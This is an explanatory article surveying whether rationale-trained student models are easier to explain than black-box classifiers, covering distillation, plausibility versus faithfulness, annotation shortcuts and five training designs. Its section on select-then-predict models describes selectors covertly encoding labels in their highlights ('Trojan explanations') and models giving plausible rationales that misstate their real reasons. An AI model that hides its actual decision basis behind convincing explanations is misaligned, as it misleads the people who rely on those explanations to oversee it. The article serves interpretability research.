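# Models trained on rationales: whether they are easier to explain than black-box classifiers, and why their explanations can fail to match their behaviour

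## What a rationale-trained student is, and what "easier to explain" can mean

A text classifier is a model that assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. In natural language inference, a standard classification task, the model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must decide whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). If the premise is "A man is playing guitar on stage" and the hypothesis is "Nobody is making music", the right label is contradiction. An ordinary classifier returns only that label, while a model trained on written reasons as well as labels also returns a reason, such as "Playing guitar is making music".

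Researchers often present the second model as more interpretable. Whether they are right depends on how the extra sentence relates to the label and on what a person needs an explanation for.

### Black boxes, teachers and students

A black-box classifier returns a label without explaining how it reached it. A model can be a black box even if anyone can download it and inspect all its parameters. In *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model*, Pan, Meng and Suk (2026) attribute the difficulty to scale, because the reasoning behind a result is "buried in thousands of trees or numerous neurons". Some methods explain such a model without changing it. Feature attribution, for example, scores each part of the input by its estimated influence on the prediction. Rationale training instead teaches the model to produce an explanation itself.

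Small models of this sort are usually trained by distillation, in which a smaller model (the student) learns from training data supplied by a large model (the teacher). This is done mainly because large models are expensive to run. Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023) note in *Distilling Step-by-Step!* that running one language model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) takes at least 350 gigabytes of GPU memory. They had a teacher write a reason for each label and trained the student on both the labels and the reasons. On one benchmark, their 770-million-parameter student outperformed the 540-billion-parameter teacher.

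A rationale is a reason given for an answer, and there are two kinds. An extractive rationale consists of words picked from the input, such as "the acting was terrible" from a film review. A free-text rationale is one that the model writes in its own words. Extraction fails when the reason depends on knowledge that the input does not contain. *WT5?!* (Narang, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) gives the example "the city government denied the protesters a permit because they feared violence". A reader knows that "they" means the government because governments sometimes fear violence from protesters, but no words in the sentence state this. Similarly, an extract from the guitar pair could pick out "playing guitar" and "making music", but neither sentence states that playing guitar is a way of making music.

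Distillation works with either extractive or free-text rationales. In *Learn from A Rationalist*, Dai and Goebel (2026) train small students on a teacher's extractive rationales, using one network to select parts of the input and another to make the prediction. Students of large language models more typically write free-text rationales, whose link to the answer is much less obvious.

### Where the claim came from

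The claim that such models are interpretable is older than the practice of distilling rationales from language models. For *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) paid crowd workers to explain the labels in the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which holds 570,000 labelled sentence pairs. Each worker saw a pair with its correct label, highlighted the words that seemed essential, and wrote an explanation using them. The researchers presented the dataset as a way to obtain "full sentence justifications of a model's decisions" and to help users decide whether to trust a model.

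Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Yourself!*, did the same for multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge and called their dataset CoS-E. They described explanations as a way to "verbalize the reasoning that the models learn during training". In one set-up, the model was given the answer and then explained it. Rajani and colleagues conceded that these explanations could not count as commonsense reasoning, but held that they made the model "more accessible and interpretable".

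In both datasets, the workers were explaining correct answers rather than a model's behaviour. A model that imitates their sentences therefore learns what a person would say in defence of the right label. This is a useful skill, but it is different from describing its own computation.

Narang and colleagues built the best-known early imitator. They trained T5, a Google model that treats every task as turning one text into another, to write a label followed by an explanation whenever the word "explain" preceded the input. Crowd raters saw the input, the predicted label and the explanation, and judged whether the explanation supported the label. For e-SNLI, a majority of raters accepted 90% of the explanations from the largest version of the model, against 78% of the human ones. The figures for CoS-E were lower, at 30% and 16%, largely because the human data was noisy. For example, one question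 asked what one fills with ink, and a worker explained the answer "printer" with "health complications".

Despite the high ratings, Narang and colleagues called their method "only a surface-level improvement of interpretability" and warned that the model "could potentially just make up a reasonable-sounding explanation" instead of accurately describing what caused its decision.

Human explanations are expensive, and from about 2022 researchers began to generate explanations with large language models. In *Explanations from Large Language Models Make Small Reasoners Better*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) used OpenAI's GPT-3 to explain training questions for a small T5 model. They counted the student's own explanations as a step "towards the goal of explainable AI". In one of their procedures, they gave GPT-3 the correct answer before asking for the explanation, so here too the student learned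 from explanations written to justify a known answer.

Recent papers still make this claim. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) treats it as established that learning from rationales improves interpretability across a range of language tasks. In *READER*, Su, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter student on rationales from GPT-5 to tell machine-written text from human writing, and they contrast it with detectors that return only a score. They are careful to write that users can inspect the evidence "stated by the detector", which may differ from the evidence it used.

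### Easier to read, easier to predict, or true to the causes

People who call a model easier to explain may mean that its output is easier to read, that its behaviour is easier to predict, or that its explanations give the real causes of its answers. A student can have one of these properties without the others.

Plausibility is how reasonable an explanation seems to a person, and it is what the raters of the T5 explanations were measuring. If "easier to explain" means giving more plausible explanations, a rationale-trained student beats a label-only classifier almost by definition, since the classifier gives no explanation. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) accepts that a fluent rationale can help people annotate data, summarise a pattern or form hypotheses, but argues that a model which produces one deserves credit for generating rationales, not yet for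 explaining its decisions.

A plausible explanation may not fit the student's answer. For example, the student might label the guitar pair "neutral" but write "Playing guitar is making music", which would lead a reader to guess that it had answered "contradiction". In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) use this kind of case to argue against scoring explanations by their resemblance to human ones. When a model gets the label wrong, an explanation that supports the right label will resemble the human text more closely than one that matches what the model did.

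Good prose doesn't indicate a good prediction either. Pan and colleagues trained a small student to narrate a statistical model's estimates, and compared a version that learned from perfect estimates with one that learned from realistic, noisy ones. The quality of the narration did not depend on the quality of the estimates, and the student repeated the statistical model's errors in the same confident style. The researchers also checked the narrations against a numerical breakdown of the statistical model's estimates, and 98.8% passed on real school data. This check is stricter than asking raters, but it tests whether the student's text matches the model it learned from, not how the student itself arrives at a number.

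Simulatability is how much an explanation improves an observer's predictions of a model's outputs. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), every language model tested gave explanations that improved predictions of its behaviour, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. This result may not apply to small students, because the models tested were general-purpose models explaining themselves, and the same paper suggests that weak models explain themselves less faithfully.

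An observer may be able to predict a model's answer without understanding why the model gave it. If the student writes "It is a contradiction to say that nobody is making music", an observer can name the label without seeing the premise or the hypothesis, and without learning why the student chose it. An explanation that reveals the label by itself in this way is said to leak the label. Using a trained model as the observer, Hase and colleagues estimated that about 97% of the human explanations in e-SNLI and about 85% of those in CoS-E leak the label. They do not treat leakage as a defect, since a good explanation will often make the answer obvious. But evaluators need to account for leakage before they count an observer's success in the explanation's favour.

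Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what produced the model's answer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue for keeping it separate from the other two. They describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. A person using it would soon learn to trust the answers with the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions. The highlights would be useful even though they had no connection with how the system decided.

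Faithful explanations can look poor. Camburu and colleagues recall a document classifier that separated texts about Christianity from texts about atheism with 94% accuracy by using words in the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". A faithful explanation of one of its answers would have cited "Posting". Raters would have rejected that as a reason, even though the developers needed to know that the classifier was using it.

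How much faithfulness matters depends on the use. A plausible explanation may be enough for someone who wants a quick justification to check against the text. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning. In that case a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome, because it can lead the judge to trust a score they would not have trusted without it. Human ratings do not solve this problem because, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by reading it; if they understood the model well enough to do so, they would not need the explanation.

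### Faithfulness as a matter of degree

Probably no explanation is strictly faithful, and Jacovi and Goldberg called a strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn". They argued that an explanation approximates a much larger computation and so loses information, which means it will fail to match the computation on some inputs. Anyone who searches for such an input can expect to find one, and can then declare the method unfaithful. Researchers had been doing this to one method after another, which Jacovi and Goldberg thought unproductive, because a test that every method fails doesn't help anyone choose between them.

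They proposed assessing how faithful explanations are across different models and tasks, and across different inputs. A method might be faithful enough for judging film reviews but not for answering questions. Similarly, a user could rely on a model's explanations for one group of similar cases and ignore them for another.

The proposal calls for a measure of degree but does not supply one, a gap its proponents acknowledged. The matter is still in dispute. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing faithfulness tests do not suit the explanations that language models give of their own behaviour. One reason it gives is that some tests assume similar inputs should produce similar behaviour, whereas these models are so sensitive to small changes in wording that merely asking for an explanation can lower their accuracy.

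Reporting faithfulness as one average figure is also risky. If a student's explanations are accurate on nine inputs in ten, the tenth may still be the kind on which the student uses a bad method, which is when the user most needs an accurate explanation. The scale across inputs is therefore the more valuable half of the proposal, as the guitar pair shows.

### The word "nobody"

The workers who wrote SNLI's hypotheses each saw a photo caption, which served as the premise, and wrote one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Many wrote the false sentence by negating something, which was quick. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It got 67% of SNLI right, where always guessing the most common label would have got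 34%. Negation words such as "nobody" were strong signs of contradiction. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, reached 69% with a neural network. They also counted words that gave the label away, and all 52 occurrences of "nobody" in the hypotheses they counted were labelled contradiction.

A feature like this is a shortcut, meaning that it correlates with the right label in the data but is not a good reason for it. Fifty-two occurrences are few for a corpus of that size, and Gururangan and colleagues stress that even the words that best predict a label are infrequent. But the workers had many such habits, and the effects add up. Three stronger models, which were also given the premise, scored between 92% and 93% on the items that the hypothesis-only classifier had got right, and between 69% and 73% on the rest. Some of the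 remaining items may be harder, so the gap does not measure reliance on shortcuts exactly, but it is hard to explain if the models used no shortcuts.

A student trained on SNLI could therefore label the guitar pair correctly from the word "nobody" alone. Such a student would still answer "contradiction" if the premise were changed to "A man is asleep on an empty stage". For the original pair, it could have written "Playing guitar is making music", because it has also learned what people write about pairs like that one. A rater would accept that sentence, and an observer could work out the label from the sentence and the pair, but the sentence would be a false account of where the label came from.

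A result from Camburu and colleagues seems to count against this worry. They trained one model to predict labels from the hypothesis alone and another to generate explanations from the same input. On the first 100 test items, 66 of the labels were correct, but only about 7 of the explanations were. They concluded that it is much harder to write a correct explanation from spurious cues than to guess a correct label. This is good evidence that a student which writes good explanations uses the premise when it writes them, but it doesn't show what the student uses when it picks the label. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, note that a large model could learn both to imitate rationales and to predict labels well without relying on shared information.

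A student has answered "contradiction" for this pair and written "Playing guitar is making music". The dispute over rationale-trained students is about two questions. The first is whether training on such sentences makes it more likely that the answer came from the guitar rather than the word "nobody". The second is whether a person who reads the sentence learns more about the student than they could learn about a label-only classifier by examining it with other tools.

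## How the rationale and the answer are connected inside the student

The sentence "Playing guitar is making music" can influence the student's answer only if the student writes it before choosing the label "contradiction". Even then, the student may have taken the label straight from the word "nobody".

Researchers have built such students in five main ways. Below, x is the input, r is the rationale and y is the label. An arrow from one to another means that the first can influence the second. P(y | x) is the probability the student assigns to y given x. Training adjusts the student's parameters to reduce its loss, a number that grows as the student assigns less probability to the target text.

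### The multi-task student

Hsieh and colleagues called their method Distilling Step-by-Step. They showed the teacher, Google's PaLM, about ten worked examples of a task, each with an input, a reason and a label, and then gave it new inputs. The teacher followed the pattern and wrote a reason and a label for each. The researchers then trained a small T5 student on every input twice. When the input began with the prefix "[label]", the student had to write the label, and when it began with "[rationale]", it had to write the teacher's reason. The loss is a weighted sum:

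L = L_label + λ L_rationale

L_label measures the student's error on the labels, L_rationale measures its error on the reasons, and λ sets how much the reasons count.

In 2023, a student of this kind with 220 million parameters needed 12.5% of the e-SNLI training data to beat the same model trained on all of it with labels alone. It needed 75% fewer examples on ANLI, a harder inference dataset, 25% fewer on commonsense questions and 20% fewer on arithmetic word problems. Hsieh and colleagues considered giving the student the rationale as an extra input, but a large model would then have had to write one for every new case. With the two prefixes, a user can ask for the label alone, which takes no more computation than running an ordinary classifier.

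The same convenience limits what the rationale can explain. The student predicts the label from the input (x → y) and separately generates the rationale from the input (x → r), without using either output to produce the other. The rationale therefore cannot influence the label it accompanies, and the labels would be exactly the same if nobody requested rationales.

The teacher's rationales can still affect the labels through training, because both runs use the same parameters. After training on thousands of explanations, the student may have learned to compare the premise with the hypothesis, and it may do so when it labels the guitar pair. In that case, rationale training has improved its method. But that method still produces the sentence about the guitar separately, and the student doesn't use the sentence to choose the label.

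The loss also doesn't require the student's label and rationale to agree, because no term compares them. One term compares the student's label with the correct label, and the other compares its rationale with the teacher's.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Maximize Mutual Information for Chain-of-Thought Distillation*, criticise the method on this ground. They had GPT-4 rate the student's rationales for coherence and relevance, and checked on 50 random test items whether better rationales went with correct labels. The correlation was 0.66 on commonsense questions, but only 0.26 on ANLI, 0.12 on arithmetic problems and 0.05 on e-SNLI, and none of the last three was statistically significant. These low correlations are weak evidence that the rationale and the answer are disconnected. A student that gets about 90% of e-SNLI right will make about five mistakes in 50 items,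 which is too few to reveal much. The 0.66 correlation is ambiguous too, since the student may give both a correct label and a good rationale because the question is easy, without either depending on the other.

Chen and colleagues added a third term to the loss that pushes the student's outputs in the two runs closer together. The correlation rose to 0.42 on the arithmetic problems but stayed near zero on e-SNLI. A term like this can make the label and the rationale more consistent with each other, but it does not make the label causally depend on the rationale.

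### The label-first student

A label-first student writes both in one output, with the label at the front. The T5 model of Narang and colleagues worked this way, and Wiegreffe and colleagues describe the joint approach as the most common one for free-text rationales. The probability of the whole output splits into two factors:

P(y, r | x) = P(y | x) · P(r | x, y)

The loss is the negative logarithm of this product, so the student learns to predict the label from the input and then the rationale from the input and the label. The diagram is x → y, x → r and y → r.

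Conditioning the rationale r on the label y improves on the multi-task student because the rationale is less likely to support a different label. Wiegreffe and colleagues argue that a rationale should depend on the label as well as the input. They imagine a text annotated for several tasks, such as identifying the senses of its words and finding expressions that refer to the same thing. A model given only the text would produce the same rationale for every task.

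However, there is no arrow from r back to y. By the time the student writes the first word of the rationale, the label is fixed. (A partial exception is beam search, a way of generating text that keeps several unfinished outputs and returns the most probable complete one. A label with an easily written explanation can then beat a slightly more probable label without one.)

An explanation given after the fact can still be true. People often decide first and then report their reasons correctly, and a student could do the same if its rationale drew on the same processing of the input as its label. Wiegreffe and colleagues found some evidence of such a link in T5. But the training loss does not require this link, so the student can write "Playing guitar is making music" after "contradiction" whether it based that label on the guitar or on the word "nobody".

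### The rationale-first student

Putting the rationale in front gives it a chance to matter. Large language models do the same when they reason in writing before they answer, which researchers call chain of thought. In the notation of *Unveiling and Causalizing CoT* (2025), the probability again splits into two factors, which for a student are:

P(r, y | x) = P(r | x) · P(y | x, r)

For comparison, Hsieh and colleagues trained a student of this kind with a single loss over the rationale and label joined into one sequence. It was less accurate than their multi-task student.

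The diagram is x → r, r → y and x → y. The label can now depend on the rationale, but P(y | x, r) still contains x. The student still receives the whole guitar pair as input when it generates the label, so it can base the label on the word "nobody" without using the rationale it wrote. If the label is right, the loss is equally low whether or not the student used the rationale.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, tested whether language models' answers depend on their written reasoning or directly on the instructions. They first kept the instructions fixed and inserted errors into the reasoning. They then kept the reasoning fixed and changed the instructions, for example by adding that the user believed a certain wrong answer. If the answer changes only with the reasoning, the model is following a chain from instructions to reasoning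 to answer, whereas if it changes only with the instructions, the reasoning is a by-product.

GPT-3.5 Turbo did both, depending on the task. On school mathematics problems, corrupting the reasoning cut its accuracy from 74% to 2%, while the misleading remark made almost no difference. On adding long numbers, corrupting the reasoning cut accuracy only from 78% to 76%, but the misleading remark cut it to 23%, even though the reasoning had not changed. When its reasoning on addition was wrong, the model still gave the right answer about 65% of the time.

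Bao and colleagues tested four models on six tasks and found that the answer depended on the reasoning alone in 4 of the 24 combinations. It depended on both the reasoning and the instructions in 10, on the instructions alone in 5, and on neither in 5. These were large, general-purpose models from 2023, not students trained for a single task, so the proportions may not hold for students. Their comparison of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with a version fine-tuned to follow instructions is more relevant. Fine-tuning reduced the average effect of the reasoning on accuracy from 20 to 18 percentage points and raised the effect of the instructions from 11 to 16. The changes are small and the training data was not a set of rationales, but they are a reason not to assume that fine-tuning on examples makes the answer depend more on the reasoning.

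Some students may also rely heavily on r, because during training they predict each label given the teacher's rationale. If those rationales leak the label as often as the human ones in e-SNLI do, a student can easily reduce the loss by copying the label from the rationale.

Such a student would pass a test like that of Bao and colleagues, because changing its rationale would change its answer. Yet the word "nobody" could still determine the answer indirectly, by leading the student to write the kind of sentence that accompanies contradictions, from which it would then infer the label "contradiction". The rationale would cause the label but would not mention what caused the rationale. The rationale is a step in the decision only if there is an arrow from r to y, but that arrow does not guarantee that the rationale fully explains the decision.

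### The free-text pipeline

A pipeline removes the arrow from x to y by using two models. The first reads the input and writes a rationale. The second reads the rationale, without the input, and chooses the label, so the diagram is x → r → y. Developers train the models separately, the first to increase P(r | x) and the second to increase P(y | r). For multiple-choice questions, the second model also sees the answer options because it needs them to choose.

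The design guarantees that the label depends on the input only through text a user can read. If the rationale for the guitar pair is "Playing guitar is making music", the second model does not receive the word "nobody" and cannot use it. A student that writes its rationale and label in one output does not offer this guarantee.

Wiegreffe and colleagues tested how well such pipelines work when the rationale has to be free text. They trained a T5 model to pick the answer from human rationales alone, then gave it rationales from the first half of a pipeline, which had never seen labels, and from a label-first student. On version 1.0 of CoS-E, the dataset of commonsense questions, the model chose the correct answer 53.47% of the time from the pipeline's rationales, 62.00% from the label-first student's and 84.84% from human rationales. On version 1.11, which offers five answer options instead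 of three, the figures were 45.45%, 53.15% and 68.63%. On e-SNLI, which has far more training data per label, accuracy was almost the same with the pipeline's rationales (89.11%) as with the label-first student's (90.52%).

In their interpretation, a model has to settle on an answer before it can write a useful reason for it, and the first model in a pipeline must do this without ever having been shown an answer. Its mistakes then pass to the second model, which cannot correct them. The comparison somewhat favours the label-first student, because that student had already written its answer, which was often right, and its rationale may simply have repeated it. Its 8.5-point advantage on version 1.0 therefore shows that its rationales point more clearly to the right answer, but not that they give better reasons.

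A second problem is that a rationale may not be enough without the question, even if the first model writes as well as a person. One CoS-E question is what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends, and the options are "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". The human rationale is "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time". This makes sense alongside the question, but the second model is not given the question, so its input doesn't specify what kind of answer is needed. When Wiegreffe and colleagues gave a model the question as well as the human rationale, its accuracy rose by 5.58 points on CoS-E version 1.0 and by 12.21 points on version 1.11. On e-SNLI the gain was only 1.05 points, probably because the workers had been told to write explanations that could stand alone.

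A developer can restore the missing information by letting the second model read x again, but that brings back the direct arrow from x to y and removes the guarantee. The alternative is to make the rationale more complete. *Honest Students from Untrusted Teachers* (Eisenstein, Andor and colleagues, 2022) does this for questions about a passage of text. Each rationale starts as a copy of the passage, with short notes added so that each sentence makes sense without its neighbours, and then keeps only a marked-up extract. A large teacher model produced the examples through a series of prompts, and the researchers trained the student only on rationales that had led to correct answers. They call the student "honest" because its rationale is a bottleneck between the passage and the answer. The student can have this property even though the teacher does not.

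The second half of the pipeline can fairly be called "honest", because the user sees everything the second model receives. The first half is still a black box, and the rationale does not show the user why the first model wrote it. If the word "nobody" led that model to write a typical contradiction sentence, the second model will base its answer on that sentence, so the shortcut may have determined the answer before the second model ran.

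### The select-then-predict model

Extractive rationales allow a stricter version of the pipeline. One network, the selector, marks each input word as in or out. A second network, the predictor, receives only the selected words, with everything else replaced by zeros, and chooses the label. The diagram is x → selected words → y. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, use the term "certification of exclusion" for the resulting guarantee that an unselected word contributes nothing to the predictor's calculation.

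Usually nobody tells the selector which words to choose. The two networks train together on labels alone, with a loss of this form:

L = L_prediction + λ (number of words selected − target number)²

The first term rewards correct labels and the second keeps the selection short. This setup is hard to train because the selector learns what is important from the predictor, while the predictor can only learn from what the selector gives it. Dai and Goebel call this a "chicken and egg" problem and show that it is worse for small networks.

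Their remedy is REKD (Rationale Extraction with Knowledge Distillation), presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026. A large select-then-predict model acts as the teacher. The method adds two terms to the student's own loss. One measures the difference between the student's and teacher's selection probabilities for each word, and the other measures the difference between their label probabilities. Early in training, the method softens both sets of probabilities so that the student learns roughly which words matter. It then gradually sharpens them until each word is clearly selected or left out.

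Dai and Goebel tested REKD on film reviews, where the models could select about 10% of the words, and on two image datasets, where they could select about 15% of the patches. The accuracies below are averages over ten runs.

| Data | Student | Select-then-predict, no teacher | With REKD | Ordinary classifier, whole input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | BERT Small | 88.1% | 90.6% | 88.9% |
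| IMDB film reviews | BERT Mini | 86.3% | 89.2% | 87.7% |
| CIFAR-10 images | ViT Small | 88.9% | 96.8% | 98.1% |
| CIFAR-10 images | ViT Tiny | 79.7% | 93.6% | 96.8% |
| CIFAR-100 images (20 classes) | ViT Small | 77.9% | 84.5% | 94.4% |
| CIFAR-100 images (20 classes) | ViT Tiny | 64.5% | 77.7% | 90.3% |

The teacher helped every student. On film reviews, the students beat classifiers of the same size that read the whole text, but those classifiers had no teacher, so the comparison does not show that reading less is better. On the harder image task, the restriction still lowered scores by 10 to 13 points.

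Dai and Goebel measured success only by accuracy. They chose not to score the rationales by their overlap with human highlights because, as the "Posting" example showed, a rationale should show when the model relies on a bad feature. But this assumes that the predictor uses the selected words for their meaning, which the design does not guarantee.

### How a selector can pass on the label

The selector reads the whole input, so it can work out the label and pass it to the predictor through its choice of words. Suppose it selects a word near the start of the text for every contradiction and a word near the end for every entailment. The predictor can then learn to infer the label from the word's position and ignore the word itself. For the guitar pair, a user might see "guitar" highlighted and take the word for evidence, even though the predictor used only its position.

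*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls such highlights Trojan explanations. The selector could also encode the label in the number of words it selects, or by selecting commas for one label and full stops for another. The highlights would still be faithful by the usual definition, because the predictor received nothing else, but they would mean something different from what the user supposed.

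Codes of this kind can be very short. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) proves that when the input determines the label without noise, a selector can encode the label by selecting a single feature, provided there are at least as many features as labels. The guitar pair has enough features, with eleven words for the task's three labels. The paper also proves that a loss that penalises longer selections favours a one-word code. Researchers keep rationales short so that people can read them, but this also favours such codes.

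Jacovi and Goldberg describe a subtler failure that involves no code. In their example, a reviewer calls a film about the history of Iran interesting but is disappointed that it is so short. The selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews and chooses the label on that basis, but it passes "disappointed" to the predictor, a word that people would accept as a reason. The predictor then predicts "negative" from the meaning of "disappointed", yet changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would have changed the answer. Similarly, a selector could choose "contradiction" because of "nobody" but pass "playing guitar" to the predictor.

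To see whether selections carry hidden information, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate network to predict a model's decisions from the pattern of selected and unselected positions, without seeing the words. On film reviews, its predictions were correct 69% of the time for one well-known model and 54% for a model whose selector and predictor had trained separately (chance was 50%). As they point out, this does not prove that the predictor used the pattern. Real evidence may also tend to appear in certain positions, for instance if angry reviewers put their verdict first.

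More recent tests examine the predictor itself. Liu and colleagues had a selector pick 10% of each beer review at random and trained a predictor on the fragments. It learned to label about 95% of its training reviews correctly. A predictor trained on full reviews got only about 58% right from the same fragments, so the fragments held little real evidence. Some of the 95% must be memorisation, since the first predictor did much worse on new reviews. Still, the experiment shows how the selector and predictor can develop a code by accident. A full stop carries no information about a beer, but if the selector happens to pick full stops more often from positive reviews, the predictor will start to treat them as a positive sign. The selector then gets a lower loss for picking them, and the association grows. This can happen even when the dataset itself contains no shortcuts.

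The researchers then trained an attacker, a second selector that picks words from a review to make the predictor give the wrong label. It succeeded very often against standard models. Some of these successes could be legitimate, because a positive review may contain real complaints. But when they also trained the predictor to output 50–50 on whatever the attacker selected, the attacker's success rate fell to about chance, and overlap with human highlights rose by up to 9 points.

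The clearest demonstration comes from a master's thesis, *Investigating Unfaithful Behavior in Neural Rationale Models* (Holvoet, 2025). It used FEVER, a dataset in which a model reads a claim and a document and decides whether the document supports or refutes the claim. The task is close to impossible without the claim, and a model trained on the documents alone reached 56%. Holvoet trained select-then-predict models with a penalty for selecting any word of the claim. The best of them selected none of it, so their predictors never saw the claim they were supposed to check, but they still scored 78% and 80% on the test set. When Holvoet gave the same selections to a predictor trained separately on full inputs, it scored 49%.

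That predictor had been trained on complete texts, which may have lowered its score a little, but the results are difficult to explain unless the selectors were making the decision and passing it on. The penalty pushed them towards this behaviour, so the experiment mainly shows that it is possible. However, some models did much the same without the penalty. Depending on their random starting values, these models selected from 2% to 94% of the claim, and some of those that selected least still scored 75% to 77%. Others selected nearly all of it, and an independent predictor could use their selections almost as well as their own predictor. Two students with the same design, data and loss can therefore differ in whether their highlights are evidence.

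Whether REKD's student learns a covert code is an open question. Dai and Goebel acknowledge that select-then-predict models can learn such codes, and argue that copying a teacher's selections leaves the student less freedom to invent one. That seems right, but the teacher also learned to select and predict jointly, and if it developed a code, the student would inherit it. High accuracy cannot rule this out, since a code produces high accuracy too. Holvoet's check with an independent predictor would be an easy way to find out.

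Jacovi and Goldberg suggest avoiding the problem by reversing the order. The predictor first labels the full text, the selector then finds words that support that label, and a final step checks that the predictor gives the same label from those words alone. The selector cannot make the decision for the predictor, because the predictor has already made it, and accuracy does not suffer, because the label comes from the full text. But the highlights are now evidence for the answer and no longer its whole basis, as with a label-first student whose rationale someone has checked.

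The five designs compare as follows.

| Design | Paths of influence | Can the rationale affect the answer? | Can the answer bypass the rationale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-task student | x → y; x → r | No, they come from separate runs | Yes, always |
| Label-first student | x → y; x → r; y → r | No, except under beam search | Yes |
| Rationale-first student | x → r; r → y; x → y | Yes | Yes, because the student still sees the input |
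| Free-text pipeline | x → r → y | Yes | No, but a hidden decision may have shaped the rationale |
| Select-then-predict model | x → selected words → y | Yes | No unselected word reaches the predictor, but the selector can signal the label through its choice |

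## What accuracy gains reveal about the use of rationales

Students trained on rationales often score higher than students trained on labels alone, but this does not show that they reach their answers through the reasons they write. The multi-task student's accuracy also rises, even though its labels never depend on its rationales. Researchers have since tested whether students that write the label and the rationale in one output can also gain accuracy without relying on their rationales. They moved the rationale, jumbled its words or replaced it with a wrong one, and then measured the change in accuracy.

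### Moving and shuffling the rationale

In *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024) trained three small student models on three multiple-choice datasets. CommonsenseQA covers everyday knowledge with five options per question, OpenbookQA covers elementary science with four, and QuaRel covers physical comparisons with two, such as whether a nerd or a bodybuilder is likely to pitch a baseball faster. The teacher model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, received each question with its correct answer and generated a rationale.

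Some students learned from labels alone, some from rationales placed before the label, and some from rationales placed after it. The researchers then repeated the last two conditions with the words in each training rationale shuffled. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Data | Student | Labels only | Rationale before | Rationale after | Shuffled, before | Shuffled, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
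| CommonsenseQA | GPT-2 | 63.11 | 67.20 | 70.92 | 34.56 | 69.56 |
| CommonsenseQA | Phi-1.5 | 67.77 | 70.83 | 72.56 | 19.37 | 72.19 |
| CommonsenseQA | Gemma-2B | 68.53 | 70.61 | 72.64 | 25.80 | 71.13 |
| OpenbookQA | GPT-2 | 60.20 | 69.71 | 70.26 | 41.64 | 70.15 |
| OpenbookQA | Phi-1.5 | 56.81 | 63.49 | 72.49 | 38.81 | 69.51 |
| OpenbookQA | Gemma-2B | 58.15 | 65.85 | 68.93 | 35.17 | 67.28 |
| QuaRel | GPT-2 | 59.05 | 66.27 | 71.04 | 32.88 | 70.56 |
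| QuaRel | Phi-1.5 | 76.82 | 79.99 | 81.36 | 45.28 | 81.01 |
| QuaRel | Gemma-2B | 73.39 | 74.90 | 78.16 | 20.52 | 76.50 |

Rationales improved every student's accuracy, and in all nine comparisons they improved it more when they came after the label. Some of the differences between the two positions are small. The smallest, on OpenbookQA, is about three of the 500 test questions.

A label-first student gives its answer before its rationale, so the accuracy gain from training on rationales must come from how that training changed its parameters. A user can stop the student after the label without losing accuracy, which is why *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025) does not score the label-then-rationale mode separately.

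Shuffling the rationales supports this explanation. GPT-2 still scored 69.56% on CommonsenseQA when trained with jumbled rationales after the label. No student lost more than three points on any dataset, and all of them still outperformed the students trained on labels alone. A jumbled sentence contains no argument, so these students did not need one to improve.

The accuracy gains depended on which words the rationales contained. Wadhwa and colleagues used a form of feature attribution to pick the 15 words or word pieces in each rationale that most influenced the label, out of about 36 on average. Training on these fragments, even in random order, worked about as well as training on full rationales. Words that human annotators picked as important helped less. With 15 words that resemble the label in general usage, GPT-2 scored 63.81% on CommonsenseQA, almost the same as with no rationale.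 A word such as "strength" seems to help because it connects bodybuilders with throwing, a connection that "bodybuilder" alone does not provide.

Perhaps, then, the student learns better associations between questions and answers, which would improve how it chooses labels. The researchers found a sign of this inside GPT-2, which processes text in successive layers, by estimating how strongly each layer already favoured the final label. On questions that all versions answered correctly, the student trained with rationales after the label became confident several layers earlier than the others. However, a student that had learned to react to the word "nobody" could also become confident early, so early confidence does not show that the student has a good reason for its label.

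The experiment also does not show how closely the added text must fit the question. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) reports finding no earlier work on label-first students that used either of two controls. One adds a sentence of the same length with no content, and the other adds a reason taken from a different question. If reasons from other questions worked equally well, the gain would have little to do with explaining the specific answer.

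In a note on intended use, Wadhwa and colleagues write that rationales "make the model more interpretable than a blackbox classifier", though they warn that fully explaining a student model may still be difficult. Their results weaken the claim about interpretability, because their most accurate student models label questions without writing a rationale and would score nearly as well if they had been trained to write gibberish rationales.

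### When the student depends on what it writes

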